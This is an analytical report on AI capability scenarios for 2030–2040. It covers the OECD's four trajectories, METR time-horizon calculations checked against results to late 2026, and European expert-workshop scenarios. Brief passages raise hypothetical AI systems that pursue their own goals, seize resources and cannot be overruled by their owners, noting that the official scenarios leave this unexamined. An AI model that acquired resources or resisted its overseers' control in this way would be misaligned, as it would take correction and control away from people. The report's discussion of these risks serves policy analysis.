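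If progress slows instead, AI in 2030 is still clearly better than in 2025. It can answer expert questions in any field with few errors and reason at a researcher's level about well-structured problems in mathematics and science. It is a useful assistant for computer work that would take a person hours or days, if someone defines the task and reviews important decisions. Robots stay mostly in controlled places such as warehouses and laboratories. Hobbs and colleagues compare the slowdown with that in antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and more slowly once they had found the easy ones. Cost could slow progress, since each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used roughly 100 times as much computation as the last. But companies were already committing large sums, and one projection put capital spending by the five highest-spending American companies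 at $736 billion over 2025 and 2026.

In the third scenario, progress continues, with as much change in the five years to 2030 as in the previous five. People set the direction and limits, and AI does much of the remaining work, including digital projects that would take a professional about a month. AI still cannot learn continuously as people do, but it comes close by combining large working memories, stored notes and frequent retraining. Some robots work outside factories and interact with people. The precedent for this scenario is Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips over five decades. The argument for it is that scaling has brought reliable gains over many orders of magnitude, and enough power and chips seem to be available until about 2030. The main argument against it is that memory, originality and self-correction may be hard to improve with any known method.

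In the trajectory where progress accelerates, AI matches people in most or all cognitive abilities by 2030. It learns continuously, handles almost any professional task on a computer, and pursues broad strategic goals that it can revise as circumstances change. Robots are much better but still perform worse than people in most jobs they weren't specifically built for. Progress accelerates partly because AI increasingly helps to write software and run experiments. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to DNA sequencing, whose costs fell at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020 as new techniques arrived. In support of the trajectory, they note that AI had already produced better algorithms for data centres and chip design. Their reasons for doubt are the trial in which AI slowed developers down, the chance that shortages of computing power or energy would hold research back, and the tendency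 for good ideas to become harder to find.

The interviewees expected AI abilities that fit the slowing and continuing scenarios, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought even superintelligence was possible by 2030, while others thought AI would probably take decades to match people. Hobbs and colleagues do not report how many held each view.

### Eight variants

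The main scenarios keep the present balance between AI's abilities, with language ahead of robotics. Since that balance could change, each scenario has two variants.

| Variant | Main scenario | What is different | Changed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a narrow tool | Stalls | Better at limited problems such as coding, theorem proving or diagnosis | Problem solving 3 |
| Simple AI agents | Stalls | Monitors its own work well enough for simple computer tasks | Metacognition 3 |
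| Simple robots | Slows | Robots cope with clutter, weather and changing light | Manipulation 3, robotic intelligence 3 |
| Socially limited AI | Slows | Analyses social situations in text but handles live groups badly | Social interaction 2 |
| Forgetful AI | Continues | Cannot durably learn what was missing from its training data | Social interaction 2, problem solving 3, knowledge and memory 3 |
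| Digital-only AI | Continues | Very limited physical skills | Vision 3, manipulation 2, robotic intelligence 2 |
| AGI | Accelerates | Robotics catches up with thinking | All nine at 5 |
| Superintelligence | Accelerates | Exceeds the most capable people at most or all tasks | Seven above 5, two physical scales at 5 |

In the Forgetful AI scenario, weak memory also lowers the scores for problem solving and social interaction, because both depend on remembering what happened earlier. A single unsolved technical problem could therefore greatly affect which jobs AI can do.

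The AGI variant adds less than its name suggests. AI in the main accelerating scenario already scores 5 on all seven scales outside robotics, which would be enough for AGI in the usual sense. Hobbs and colleagues also require human-level physical skills, so a government official who looked only at that variant could mistake AGI for a remote possibility within one scenario.

Superintelligence poses a different difficulty because the scale ends at human level. The paper uses ">5" for systems beyond that point, which doesn't show how far beyond it they are. A system slightly better than the best human scientist and one that did a century of science in a week would both be rated ">5". There is also no written description of a level 6, so nobody could use the scale to check whether a system had reached it.

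The OECD distinguishes between AI that exceeds people by doing what they do faster, more accurately or on a larger scale, and AI that does intellectual work no person can do. The indicators could in principle cover the first kind by adding measures of speed and accuracy. For the second, the OECD suggests only that future versions of the scale might include such abilities. The existing scales are reasonable for tracking progress towards human level, as their designers intended, but they can do no more than label superintelligence.

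### The arithmetic of task length

Hobbs and colleagues made the scenarios more concrete with figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives an AI system many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. This measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works, since AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

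The longest time horizon on software tasks available when the OECD paper was written was 137 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5. (The paper also gives 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) The horizon had doubled about every seven months over several years. The paper's figures for mid-2030 are consistent with a projection that starts 56 months earlier, in October 2025.

For a stall, the OECD assumes the horizon doubles once, from 137 to 274 minutes, and then stops growing. That is 4.6 hours, which the OECD prints as 4 hours.

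In a slowdown, each doubling takes 30% longer. If that means 30% longer than the one before, the doublings take 7 months, then 9.1, then 11.8 and so on, and *n* of them take 7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3 months. About 4.7 doublings fit into 56 months, which multiplies the horizon by about 25, to 58 hours, or 2.4 days of 24 hours. Rounder inputs of 2 hours and 57 months give 52 hours. Both results agree with the printed "2 days". If the doubling time instead rose once to 9.1 months and stayed there, the horizon would reach almost 7 days, so the slowdown must be meant to compound.

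If progress continues at one doubling every seven months, the horizon doubles eight times in 56 months. It grows 256-fold to 585 hours, or 24.4 days, which matches the published figure of 24 days.

If the horizon's growth accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and *n* doublings take 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The horizon passes one month in the spring of 2029, after about 41 months. After 15 doublings, in mid-2030, the formula gives a horizon of about 90,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues report only ">1 month" because they think the measure stops being useful beyond that length. They are right to be wary of the formula, which gives an infinite horizon after 70 months, in August 2031.

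The "days" in these results are misleading because METR counts hours of human work, but the conversion uses 24 hours to the day and 730 hours to the month. A person working eight hours a day would need 73 working days, or about three and a half months, for a 585-hour task, which the narrative for the same scenario describes as roughly a month. Similarly, an official might read "2 days" in the slowing scenario as 16 hours of work, when the calculation gives 58.

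The horizon also depends on the required success rate. At 80%, GPT-5's horizon was only 26 minutes. The same eight doublings would bring it to 111 hours, or about 14 working days.

The authors did the same for six other kinds of task, and the table shows their printed results.

| Task | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time (months) | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
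| Scientific questions | 741 min | 2.5 | 1 day | >1 month | 1 month | >1 month |
| Mathematics | 119 min | 2.9 | 3 hours | 17 days | >1 month | >1 month |
| Software | 137 min | 7 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | >1 month |
| Driving | 93 min | 20 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
| Computer use | 1.8 min | 4 | 3 min | 3 hours | >1 month | >1 month |
| Web navigation | 2.5 min | 5 | 4 min | 1 hour | 14 days | >1 month |
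| Simulated robotics | 1.8 min | 6 | 3 min | 1 hour | 2 days | >1 month |

The software estimates have the best data behind them, and the others are less reliable. The value for scientific questions is lower in the scenario where progress continues than in the one where it slows, which must be an error. For driving, the printed inputs give about 11 hours if progress continues, but the paper lists a full day. Several rows also start from tasks of about two minutes, so their 2030 values depend on many successive doublings.

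The OECD paper acknowledges that its rate of acceleration is a guess. It calculates that the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it were 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration. These dates are consistent with about 20 doublings of the time horizon, to more than 200 years of round-the-clock human work. The paper therefore dates the scenario using a measure it considers meaningless beyond a month.

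### The scenarios against the record to late 2026

By METR's estimate, the stall scenario was out of date before Hobbs and colleagues published it on 3 February 2026. On 19 December 2025, METR had added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its results with a time horizon of 289 minutes, above the 274 at which the scenario has AI levelling off. The estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and METR soon revised its whole method. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 and Opus 4.5 to 320. Doubling the new GPT-5 figure gives a ceiling of about 7 hours, which Opus 4.5 had not reached.

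Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, passed even that ceiling within weeks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Starting from 137 minutes, software horizons would have reached 12 hours in March 2027 under the OECD's continuing scenario and in February 2027 under the accelerating one. With the revised starting point of 214 minutes, the continuing scenario reaches 12 hours in November 2026, still about nine months after Opus 4.6 did. METR's estimate had a wide interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end roughly matches the revised continuing scenario for February 2026.

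Part of the reason is that Hobbs and colleagues chose a seven-month doubling time, the average since 2019. With the new tasks, METR found faster rates for recent models, with a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for those since 2024. A forecast starting from 137 minutes would pass the OECD's one-month limit in late 2028 at the 131-day rate and in late 2027 at the 89-day rate. The meaning of "continues" therefore depends heavily on which years count as the trend.

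Measurements then became less precise. METR (2026) reported in February that the best models could do almost all of the tasks in its enlarged set. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks therefore could not establish whether AI had reached the 58 hours of the slowing scenario. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days after Opus 4.6, they would reach 58 hours around the end of 2026. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, they would reach it in mid-2027, three years ahead of the scenario.

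Statisticians have also questioned what the horizon measures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in earlier years may have come from this easier range, and that growth would be a poor guide to later growth. However, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At seven months per doubling, an error of that size would shift the dates above by about eight months, which is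 too little to support the stall scenario.

A more serious doubt concerns work that is hard to check. In November 2026, METR released a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially. But METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

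Company data suggest a wide gap between tests and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or almost three years at one doubling every seven months. Naam also found that between June and October OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the lag may be increasing. This is the best evidence against predicting the continuing scenario's month-long tasks directly from test results.

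Evidence for acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists METR's main conclusions: capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

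On the OECD's accelerating curve, the pace of progress does not double until about September 2028. Anthropic seems to have reached that point two years earlier, though it is only one company and used a different measure, an internal index of capabilities. The finding weakens Hobbs and colleagues' argument against acceleration, that shortages of computing power would limit what AI assistance could achieve, because a doubling of overall progress already includes the effect of such shortages. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the doubling to estimate how much the researchers themselves sped up. Computing power was growing at its old rate, so software research must have sped up by more than two times, perhaps three. Experiments need computing power as well as researchers, so in a simple model the researchers' own speed-up is about the square of that,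 or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at roughly ten. She calls the estimate very uncertain, and the redactions make it difficult for outsiders to improve on it.

By late 2026, AI could already do more than the stall scenario or either of its variants described. A plateau could still begin in 2027, as Hobbs and colleagues allow, but at a higher level. The slowing scenario looks too pessimistic about software and structured reasoning, but it may still prove right about robots, social skills and continuous learning, on which the software measurements have little bearing. The continuing and accelerating scenarios both remain possible. Which proves closer depends largely on whether gains on checkable tasks spread to work that requires judgment.

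### Scenarios without probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the four trajectories because they consider the uncertainties too great. They have a case, since the interviewees had little confidence in their own predictions and disagreed with one another. An average of nine such opinions would look more precise than it was. Published probabilities might also tempt ministries to prepare for the most likely outcome and ignore the rest.

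On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest software horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she considered this much too conservative. She could see that she had been wrong, and in which direction, because she had written down numbers, and scenarios without probabilities don't allow this kind of correction.

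The missing probabilities make it harder for planners to decide what to fund. Suppose a labour ministry could spend €100 million now on a retraining system that would save €600 million if AI progress accelerated and nothing if it didn't. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of acceleration is above one in six, but "plausible" could mean 3% or 40%, so the ministry can't tell whether it is. Planners are usually advised to choose something acceptable in every scenario, which might lead the ministry to build a smaller system that it could expand later. That approach works for cheap, reversible decisions but is less helpful for power stations or university places, which take years to provide.

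Leaving out probabilities also leaves readers to supply their own. Many will treat the four scenarios as equally likely or settle on the middle. Two of the OECD's scenarios fall below the existing trend, one matches it and one exceeds it, so either habit leads readers to expect slower progress than the trend. The record of 2026 suggests that this expectation was mistaken. Rough probability ranges would have helped, as would a count of which scenario each interviewee thought most likely, without requiring the OECD to endorse a forecast.

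### Capabilities without consequences

The scenarios describe what AI could do and say almost nothing about the effects on jobs, elections or security. The OECD presents them as a baseline for analysing those effects and says they contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026 in that role. This separation makes sense because the effects also depend on how quickly people adopt AI and how governments respond. Hobbs and colleagues note that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow adoption. Delegations may also find it easier to comment on a description of machine memory than on unemployment figures, which they would dispute at length.

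But the division leaves out why some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted find the upper scenarios alarming. In the scenario where progress accelerates, AI systems pursue broad strategic goals, revise them and work with people "where necessary". Hobbs and colleagues do not discuss whether people would want those goals, or whether anyone could stop a system that had adopted others. They consider superintelligence plausible by 2030 and explain how it might come about, through better algorithms, more computation and AI-assisted research, but they do not present the argument that it could be catastrophic.

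## Scenarios built in expert workshops

Hobbs and colleagues describe how capable AI might be in 2030 but not its effects, which are the starting point for several official exercises. The organisers of these exercises bring invited experts together, often for only a day or two, and ask how AI might change scientific research, training at work or Europe's position in the world by 2035 or 2040. The resulting scenarios contain few figures about AI's abilities and focus much more on who controls AI, who benefits from it and how governments respond.

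### How a workshop produces scenarios

Organisers begin by choosing a question, an end date and an audience. The wording of the question can build in assumptions about AI's effects. Organisers who ask "How can AI make European research more productive?" have already assumed that it can. They could allow for unwelcome changes as well by asking "How will AI change European research by 2035?"

Participants then list drivers, the forces that could shape the answer, such as an ageing population, the price of computing power or public trust in AI. They commonly sort these by scoring each driver on its impact and on how uncertain its direction is. A high-impact driver whose direction is nearly certain, such as ageing in Europe, belongs in every scenario. Scenarios should differ in the high-impact drivers whose direction is uncertain.

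The simplest way to combine drivers is to pick two uncertain ones, give each two outcomes and cross them, which produces four scenarios. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, workers and civil-society groups, did this for 2035 with geopolitical tensions and social acceptance of AI (EESC, 2024). It called the combination of low tension and high acceptance "Artificial Intelligence for all". The method works only if the two drivers are fairly independent. If international tension usually made people distrust AI, two of the four combinations would be hard to believe.

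Two drivers rarely cover a subject as broad as AI. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses six critical uncertainties, which would allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations if each had two outcomes. In morphological analysis, the organisers list several possible outcomes for every driver in a grid and look for combinations that fit together. With 21 drivers and three outcomes each, there are 3²¹ combinations, more than 10 billion. Nobody can examine them all, so the organisers pick a few that are coherent and clearly different from one another, though another group could reasonably choose others.

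The next step is to write the stories, each of which should explain how the world gets from the present to the end date. In the EESC's optimistic scenario, relations between countries improve after the turbulence of the 2020s because climate change, the rapid spread of AI and other common challenges persuade people that cooperation is in everyone's interest. One of these challenges is competition for investment, which could just as easily drive countries apart. Weak links like this are easier to see in a written story than in a label such as "low tension", which gives readers little to dispute.

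Organisers can draw policy conclusions in two ways. In a stress test, they ask how a policy would perform in each scenario. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) suggests this as one use for its four reference scenarios, which include "Storms" and "Struggling Synergies". In backcasting, they start from a future and work backwards to the decisions it would require. Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller (2026), of the Brussels think tank CEPS, backcast policies for Europe from two futures for 2045. In one, the world coordinates, markets lead, and growth and automation are exponential. In the other, the world is fragmented, governments lead, and innovation is slower and more human-centred.

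A stress test needs scenarios that its users cannot choose, because it checks whether a policy would survive bad luck. Backcasting, by contrast, often starts from a future that somebody wants. Some official exercises mix the two, which makes it harder to tell whether a scenario is a test or a goal.

### An early case: AI in science, October 2023

In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the European Commission, asked the Commission's chief scientific advisers how to speed up the responsible use of AI in science. SAPEA, a consortium of European academy networks that supplies the advisers with evidence, held a workshop in Brussels on 26 and 27 October. The academies nominated most of the 27 experts. SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) describes their methods and conclusions.

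On the first day, participants used picture postcards as prompts to think of subjects that were getting too little attention. They chose nine topics and sorted them into five themes, one for each group. The groups then drew "futures wheels", with a change in the middle, its direct effects around it and its indirect effects further out. They considered how several impacts might combine, and presented the resulting world as the cover of a popular science magazine from 2035. On the second day, they compared that world with the present and discussed what would have to happen in between.

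Participants expected AI to be a widely used research tool by 2035 but thought it unlikely to have original ideas, such as new mathematical theorems. That judgment soon looked doubtful. In December 2023, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported new results on the cap set problem, a long-standing question in combinatorics, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The results came from their FunSearch system, which pairs a language model with an automatic checker.

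Yet in one of the workshop's stories, robots do all the science by 2035 and publish papers in their own journals. The participants had imagined a world they were not prepared to predict. This is a fair argument for writing scenarios, since a group that only made estimates would have left that world out.

Workshop participants also wondered whether an AI that governed itself might direct resources to itself and ultimately threaten humanity's existence. Their suggestions to the EU include watermarks for AI-made work, certificates for training data, funding that lasts for decades and places where people can avoid AI. None of these deals with an AI that seizes resources, probably because the organisers had asked about scientific productivity.

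### The OECD's desirable and undesirable futures

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures began its scenario work a month earlier, in September 2023, when Hamish Hobbs, later the lead author of the paper on trajectories to 2030, showed members two lists of futures. OECD staff had drawn both lists from the highest-rated items in the group's survey. The table pairs each desirable future with its nearest opposite.

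| Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|
| Controlled training and deployment of high-risk models | No governance of high-risk models |
| Strong technical tools for safe and ethical AI | No such tools |
| International cooperation on safety and ethics | A race to the bottom that prevents shared rules |
| Widely distributed benefits | Benefits for a select few |
| Controls on excessive concentrations of power | Harmful concentrations of power |
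| An empowered public and strong democratic oversight | Frequent misuse by malicious actors |

The first five pairs are opposite ends of the same scales, and only the last pair is a loose match. Lists like these cannot show which good outcomes conflict. For example, if the training of powerful models were strictly controlled, only a few large companies might be able to comply, which would concentrate power. Making the models widely available would spread the benefits but also help people who want to misuse them. Writing a set of scenarios means dealing with such conflicts, because each story combines several outcomes in one world.

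Staff planned to turn the lists into scenarios for the group's meeting on 9 November 2023. According to the OECD, members would use the scenarios to identify policies that make the beneficial futures more likely and the harmful ones less likely. This use of scenarios is closer to backcasting than to stress testing.

Some members pointed out that countries differ in wealth and political system, so the same scenario would unfold differently in each. Others observed that any scenario needs an assumption about how people respond, since a society that learns quickly will suffer less from the same technology than one that reacts slowly. One expert said that before any good future could happen, governments would need technical staff, money, legal power to impose penalties, political support, and enough international collaboration to stop AI activity from moving elsewhere.

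The OECD reports that in June 2024 co-chair Francesca Rossi listed the scenario exercises among the group's first-year achievements, and that some members asked for more of them.

### The Futures of Global AI Governance

Senior officials from member governments soon discussed the Expert Group's scenarios. They met on 15 and 16 October 2024 in the OECD's Global Strategy Group, where the topic was "Futures of Global AI Governance", with a focus on emerging and developing economies. Canada and Greece chaired the meeting. The OECD also invited countries applying for membership, other non-members, and representatives of business and trade unions to the first part (OECD, 2024). The member governments then discussed what the scenarios implied for the OECD. A few weeks later, Michael Schönstein, a co-chair of the Expert Group, told its members that their scenarios had been a key input.

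The OECD (2024) derived four scenarios from a two-by-two matrix. One dimension was safety and responsibility, and the other was inclusion and access.

| | Inclusion and access | Little inclusion or access |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety and responsibility** | Ideal: trustworthy AI that benefits everyone | Suboptimal: safety at the expense of access |
| **Little safety or responsibility** | Suboptimal: access at the expense of safety | Worst case: neither |

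The OECD's grid looks like the EESC's but has a different purpose. The EESC's scenarios differ in how tense world politics is in 2035, which the EESC cannot control, so an official can use them to test a policy. The OECD's four scenarios show what happens if governments achieve both, one or neither of two goals, safety and inclusion. An official cannot use the unsafe scenarios to test a safety law, because the law is meant to prevent them.

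The matrix is better suited to a discussion of priorities. Rich countries with leading AI companies might give more weight to safety, while countries without such companies might care more about getting access to AI at all. Presenting both middle scenarios as second-best encourages each side to admit the drawbacks of its own preference.

The matrix has no dimension for how powerful AI becomes. Rules adequate for a chatbot might be useless for a system that outperforms its supervisors, so the same quality of governance could lead to the ideal scenario with one technology and the worst with another. In the discussion of 14 November 2024, one expert made the related point that governments need to understand the technology before they can predict its effects.

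According to the OECD, members agreed at that meeting that scenario analysis was what the group did best, and they proposed two new sets of scenarios. The first would explore how AI's capabilities might evolve, and the second would build on it to describe effects on particular sectors and groups, such as healthcare, education, energy and children. A separate session on AI's capabilities took place in March 2025 (OECD, 2025), and Hobbs and colleagues published their four trajectories in February 2026.

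The OECD therefore wrote its governance scenarios before it had worked out how capable the AI in them might be. It would be better to combine them with the scenarios for AI progress. Officials could then test strong and weak governance against both stalled and accelerating progress, and see at what level of capability their current rules would fail.

### The Commission's scenarios for 2040

The European Commission used Foresight on Demand, an arrangement for ordering futures studies from outside institutes, to commission its own scenarios for AI's effect on European research and innovation. Fraunhofer ISI's *The Futures of AI* lists four partner organisations for the study and a duration of January to March 2025. Fraunhofer ISI, a German institute for innovation research, contributed a "scenario sprint", in which experts and Commission representatives developed five scenarios for 2040. In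 the interview *What can Europe's AI-future look like?*, Kerstin Cuhls, who organised the sprint, explains the scenarios to her colleague Bernd Beckert.

| Scenario | What happens | Europe's position in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe leads a unique AI revolution | American and Chinese companies stay committed to generative AI while European researchers develop new approaches | World leader |
| Safety first pays off in the long run | An AI accident leads to heavy investment in security and trustworthiness | Success that starts in niches |
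| A rearmed EU | Military investment, with large spending on infrastructure and training | Among the leaders |
| Global AGI networks | AGI and superintelligence partly make their own decisions but belong to large companies | A user of systems developed elsewhere |
| Global AI winter | AI keeps inventing facts, businesses cannot rely on it, and the investment bubble bursts | Research starts again from scratch |

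In the first three scenarios Europe catches up or takes the lead, and Cuhls stresses that each of these successes needs considerable effort. The experts did not decide which technology would bring the breakthrough in the first scenario. They considered a change of technology possible, and Cuhls mentions several alternatives to generative AI, including systems that predict outcomes and systems that act through a physical body. The scenario therefore supports funding varied research rather than a particular invention.

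Beckert calls the AI winter, in which AI disappoints, "the negative scenario", which suggests that it is the worst future in the set. The AGI scenario, in which machines far more intelligent than people partly decide for themselves, is not classed as negative. Cuhls mentions that the companies profit and that Europe uses the services to its advantage, especially in education. She does not discuss whether the owners could overrule their systems, although that would determine whether the scenario was tolerable.

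The final report, *The futures of artificial intelligence* (Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026), came out on 4 May 2026, more than a year after the sprint. It presents three scenarios instead of five and sets three priorities for Europe: acting under uncertainty, becoming more competitive through wider use of AI, and shaping a distinct European path. The report is the fifth part of the study and has seven authors, including Cuhls.

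The abstract does not name the three scenarios or mention the earlier five. The three might be the ones in which Europe catches up, since the number matches, though a set containing only successes would fit badly with the abstract's emphasis on "deep uncertainties about the future pathways of AI development". They could equally be a merged version of the five or a new set written for the final report. A citation of the study therefore needs to specify whether it refers to the sprint's five scenarios or the final report's three.

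### A worked example: safety first after an accident

The second scenario, "The EU Safety First Payoff in the Long Run", assumes a lot for such a short story. In Cuhls's account, a serious AI accident happens, the details of which the scenario deliberately leaves open. The alarmed public demands safety from everyone involved, from developers to users, and massive investment in security and credibility follows. AI then establishes itself step by step, at first in niches and mostly through systems built for a single field or application, and the European approach pays off in the long run.

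For this to happen, the accident has to be the right size. People would lose interest in a small one within weeks. A very large one could damage the economy that is supposed to pay for the investment, and in the worst case no one would survive to learn from it.

The public also has to demand safer AI rather than less AI, and it might not. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations instead of building safer ones.

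European companies would also have to be better placed than their competitors to supply what people want after the accident. American and Chinese developers would hear about it too and could spend more on their response. Europe would probably need its standards, testing laboratories and trained staff in place beforehand, because building them afterwards would take years.

Finally, buyers have to accept specialised systems even if general ones keep improving. A hospital might prefer a certified system that only reads X-rays, but it could switch if a general system became both safer and cheaper.

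If each of these four conditions had an even chance of being met, given the ones before it, the probability of the whole story would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The figure is only an illustration, but each added detail does make a scenario less probable, even though it can also make the scenario easier to picture and more convincing.

The scenario supports public investment in the security and trustworthiness of AI. This investment would also suit the final report's priority of a distinct European path, although the abstract does not connect its priorities to particular scenarios. One weakness of the scenario as an argument for this investment is that the benefit to Europe comes after an accident that the EU cannot plan for and should not want. If safety spending prevented the accident, the public would not be alerted to the risks, and the scenario would not happen. Prevention could easily be worth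 more than any market advantage, but a scenario about Europe's competitive position leaves that value out.

### Cedefop's four scenarios for skills

The European Centre for the Development of Vocational Training (Cedefop), an EU agency, documented its method in much more detail. Its report *Preparing for 2040* (2025) is about how adults will keep their skills up to date. AI became the centre of all four scenarios because experts rated it as the trend with the most influence on the others, although Cedefop had not set out to write about AI in particular.

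The work took 14 months. It began with a literature review and two online seminars in September and October 2023. Experts separated trends they considered more or less determined, such as ageing, climate change and technological change, from those that politics could alter. In November, representatives of employers, trade unions, training providers and EU institutions met in Brussels to assess 21 trends. They judged how uncertain each trend's course was and how much "impact" it would have, meaning its influence on the other trends rather than its importance to workers.

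Next, Cedefop gave the trends neutral names. For example, "Increasing replacement of human jobs by machines and AI" became "AI influence on jobs". This let staff imagine several outcomes for each trend, including some that contradicted its original name. They linked compatible outcomes into four paths by March 2024 and wrote an outline for each. In May, experts discussed whether the outlines were consistent, and 132 people answered a survey about them that autumn. Cedefop calls it a "semi-Delphi" survey, after the Delphi method, in which experts normally answer several rounds of questions and see one another's answers between rounds.

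| Scenario | AI and jobs | Who looks after skills | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A future of opportunities | AI fuels a boom, and employers compete for scarce workers | Employers, with flexible public and private training | Most workers and organisations |
| B. Left alone to ride the tide | AI disrupts most jobs | Individuals, as the state and employers step back | Those who can adapt, while a smaller group struggles |
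| C. Staying afloat | Tasks change moderately | Mostly the traditional providers | Some people, while many miss out |
| D. AI unleashed | AI takes over most tasks, with unprecedented job losses | Individuals, with little support | A few powerful players |

Scenario A requires AI to be good enough to drive an economic boom but not good enough to do the jobs that employers cannot fill. Cedefop assumes that human-centred skills remain crucial. If AI acquired those skills too, the shortage of workers could disappear, and scenario A would look more like scenario D.

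Some experts thought the course of the replacement of jobs by AI was fairly certain, while others thought it was highly uncertain. Cedefop scored this as medium uncertainty, although possibly no expert held that view. Its summary nevertheless describes all the AI trends as highly uncertain.

The survey was broader than most workshops, but some groups were much better represented than others. Thirty-nine of the respondents worked for governments and 28 for universities or research institutes, compared with 10 for industry or employers' associations and 9 for workers' or professional associations. Trade unions lose most of their power in scenario D, so their view of how that might happen would have been especially useful. The respondents also saw the scenarios only after Cedefop had written the outlines, so they could correct a scenario, but it was probably too late to propose a fifth.

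The main policy conclusion, given in the foreword, is that Europe needs a system that integrates learning in institutions, at work and by people on their own, whatever the scenario. A policy that helps in four very different futures would be strong. However, Cedefop cites its own earlier strategy paper for the argument that traditional training is no longer enough, so the idea did not come from the scenarios.

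Cedefop's central recommendation, better training, does not fit all four scenarios equally well. In scenario A, it would relieve the shortage of skilled workers. It is weakest in scenario D, where workers are worst off. There are few jobs to train for in that scenario, and people would probably need an income and some protection from the companies that control AI before they needed training. Cedefop does also call for experiments with new forms of social protection and worker representation.

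Scenario D is also the harshest future in these European sets. In it, a few players dominate AI, influence policymakers and threaten democracy. People cause the harm by using AI for control and profit, and the scenario's summary does not include AI that its owners cannot control.

Cedefop describes the scenarios as exploratory, but their presentation to the public is more persuasive. EU Reporter's *Your skills are key to a brighter AI future* describes a booming 2040 and two dystopias, and tells readers that the outcome depends on "the action Europe takes now". That is a good way to interest people in training policy, but it implies that Europe can choose some things it may not control, such as how quickly American and Chinese companies improve their models.

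### Objections to the workshop method

Relying on small invited groups is a weakness, though a less serious one than in a survey. A survey needs a representative sample because its results are percentages, whereas a scenario workshop needs someone to think of each important possibility, and one unusual participant may be enough. Possibilities can still be missed if everyone invited shares the same blind spot, or if the organisers remove the strangest idea when they reduce the material to four or five stories. SAPEA's report kept its story about robot scientists in 2035, although its main text is more cautious.

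A second objection is that the European sets centre on Europe's success. This is most obvious in the Commission's study, where Europe catches up in three of five scenarios. The choice was reasonable, because the Commission wanted to know what to do about research and innovation, and five accounts of failure would have helped it little. But readers tend to take three out of five as a 60% chance, even though nobody has estimated the probability.

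The choice also affects which dangers appear. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios that range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, a very rapid growth in AI's abilities. It traces their effects on security and human agency as well as on growth and geopolitics. The Commission's set also includes an AI winter and extremely capable AI, but there the main effect of extremely capable AI is to make the question of who leads irrelevant.

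The distant end dates are harder to defend. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science developed its first scenarios for 2030, which it published in 2025. It has since replaced them because AI capabilities, investment and use had increased significantly and geopolitics had changed dramatically. In autumn 2023, Cedefop's participants assessed their trends to 2040, and the results came out in 2025. Hobbs and colleagues could not rule out superintelligence by 2030. If it arrived then, a scenario for 2040 would have to cover ten years with superintelligence, which most of these scenarios do not describe.

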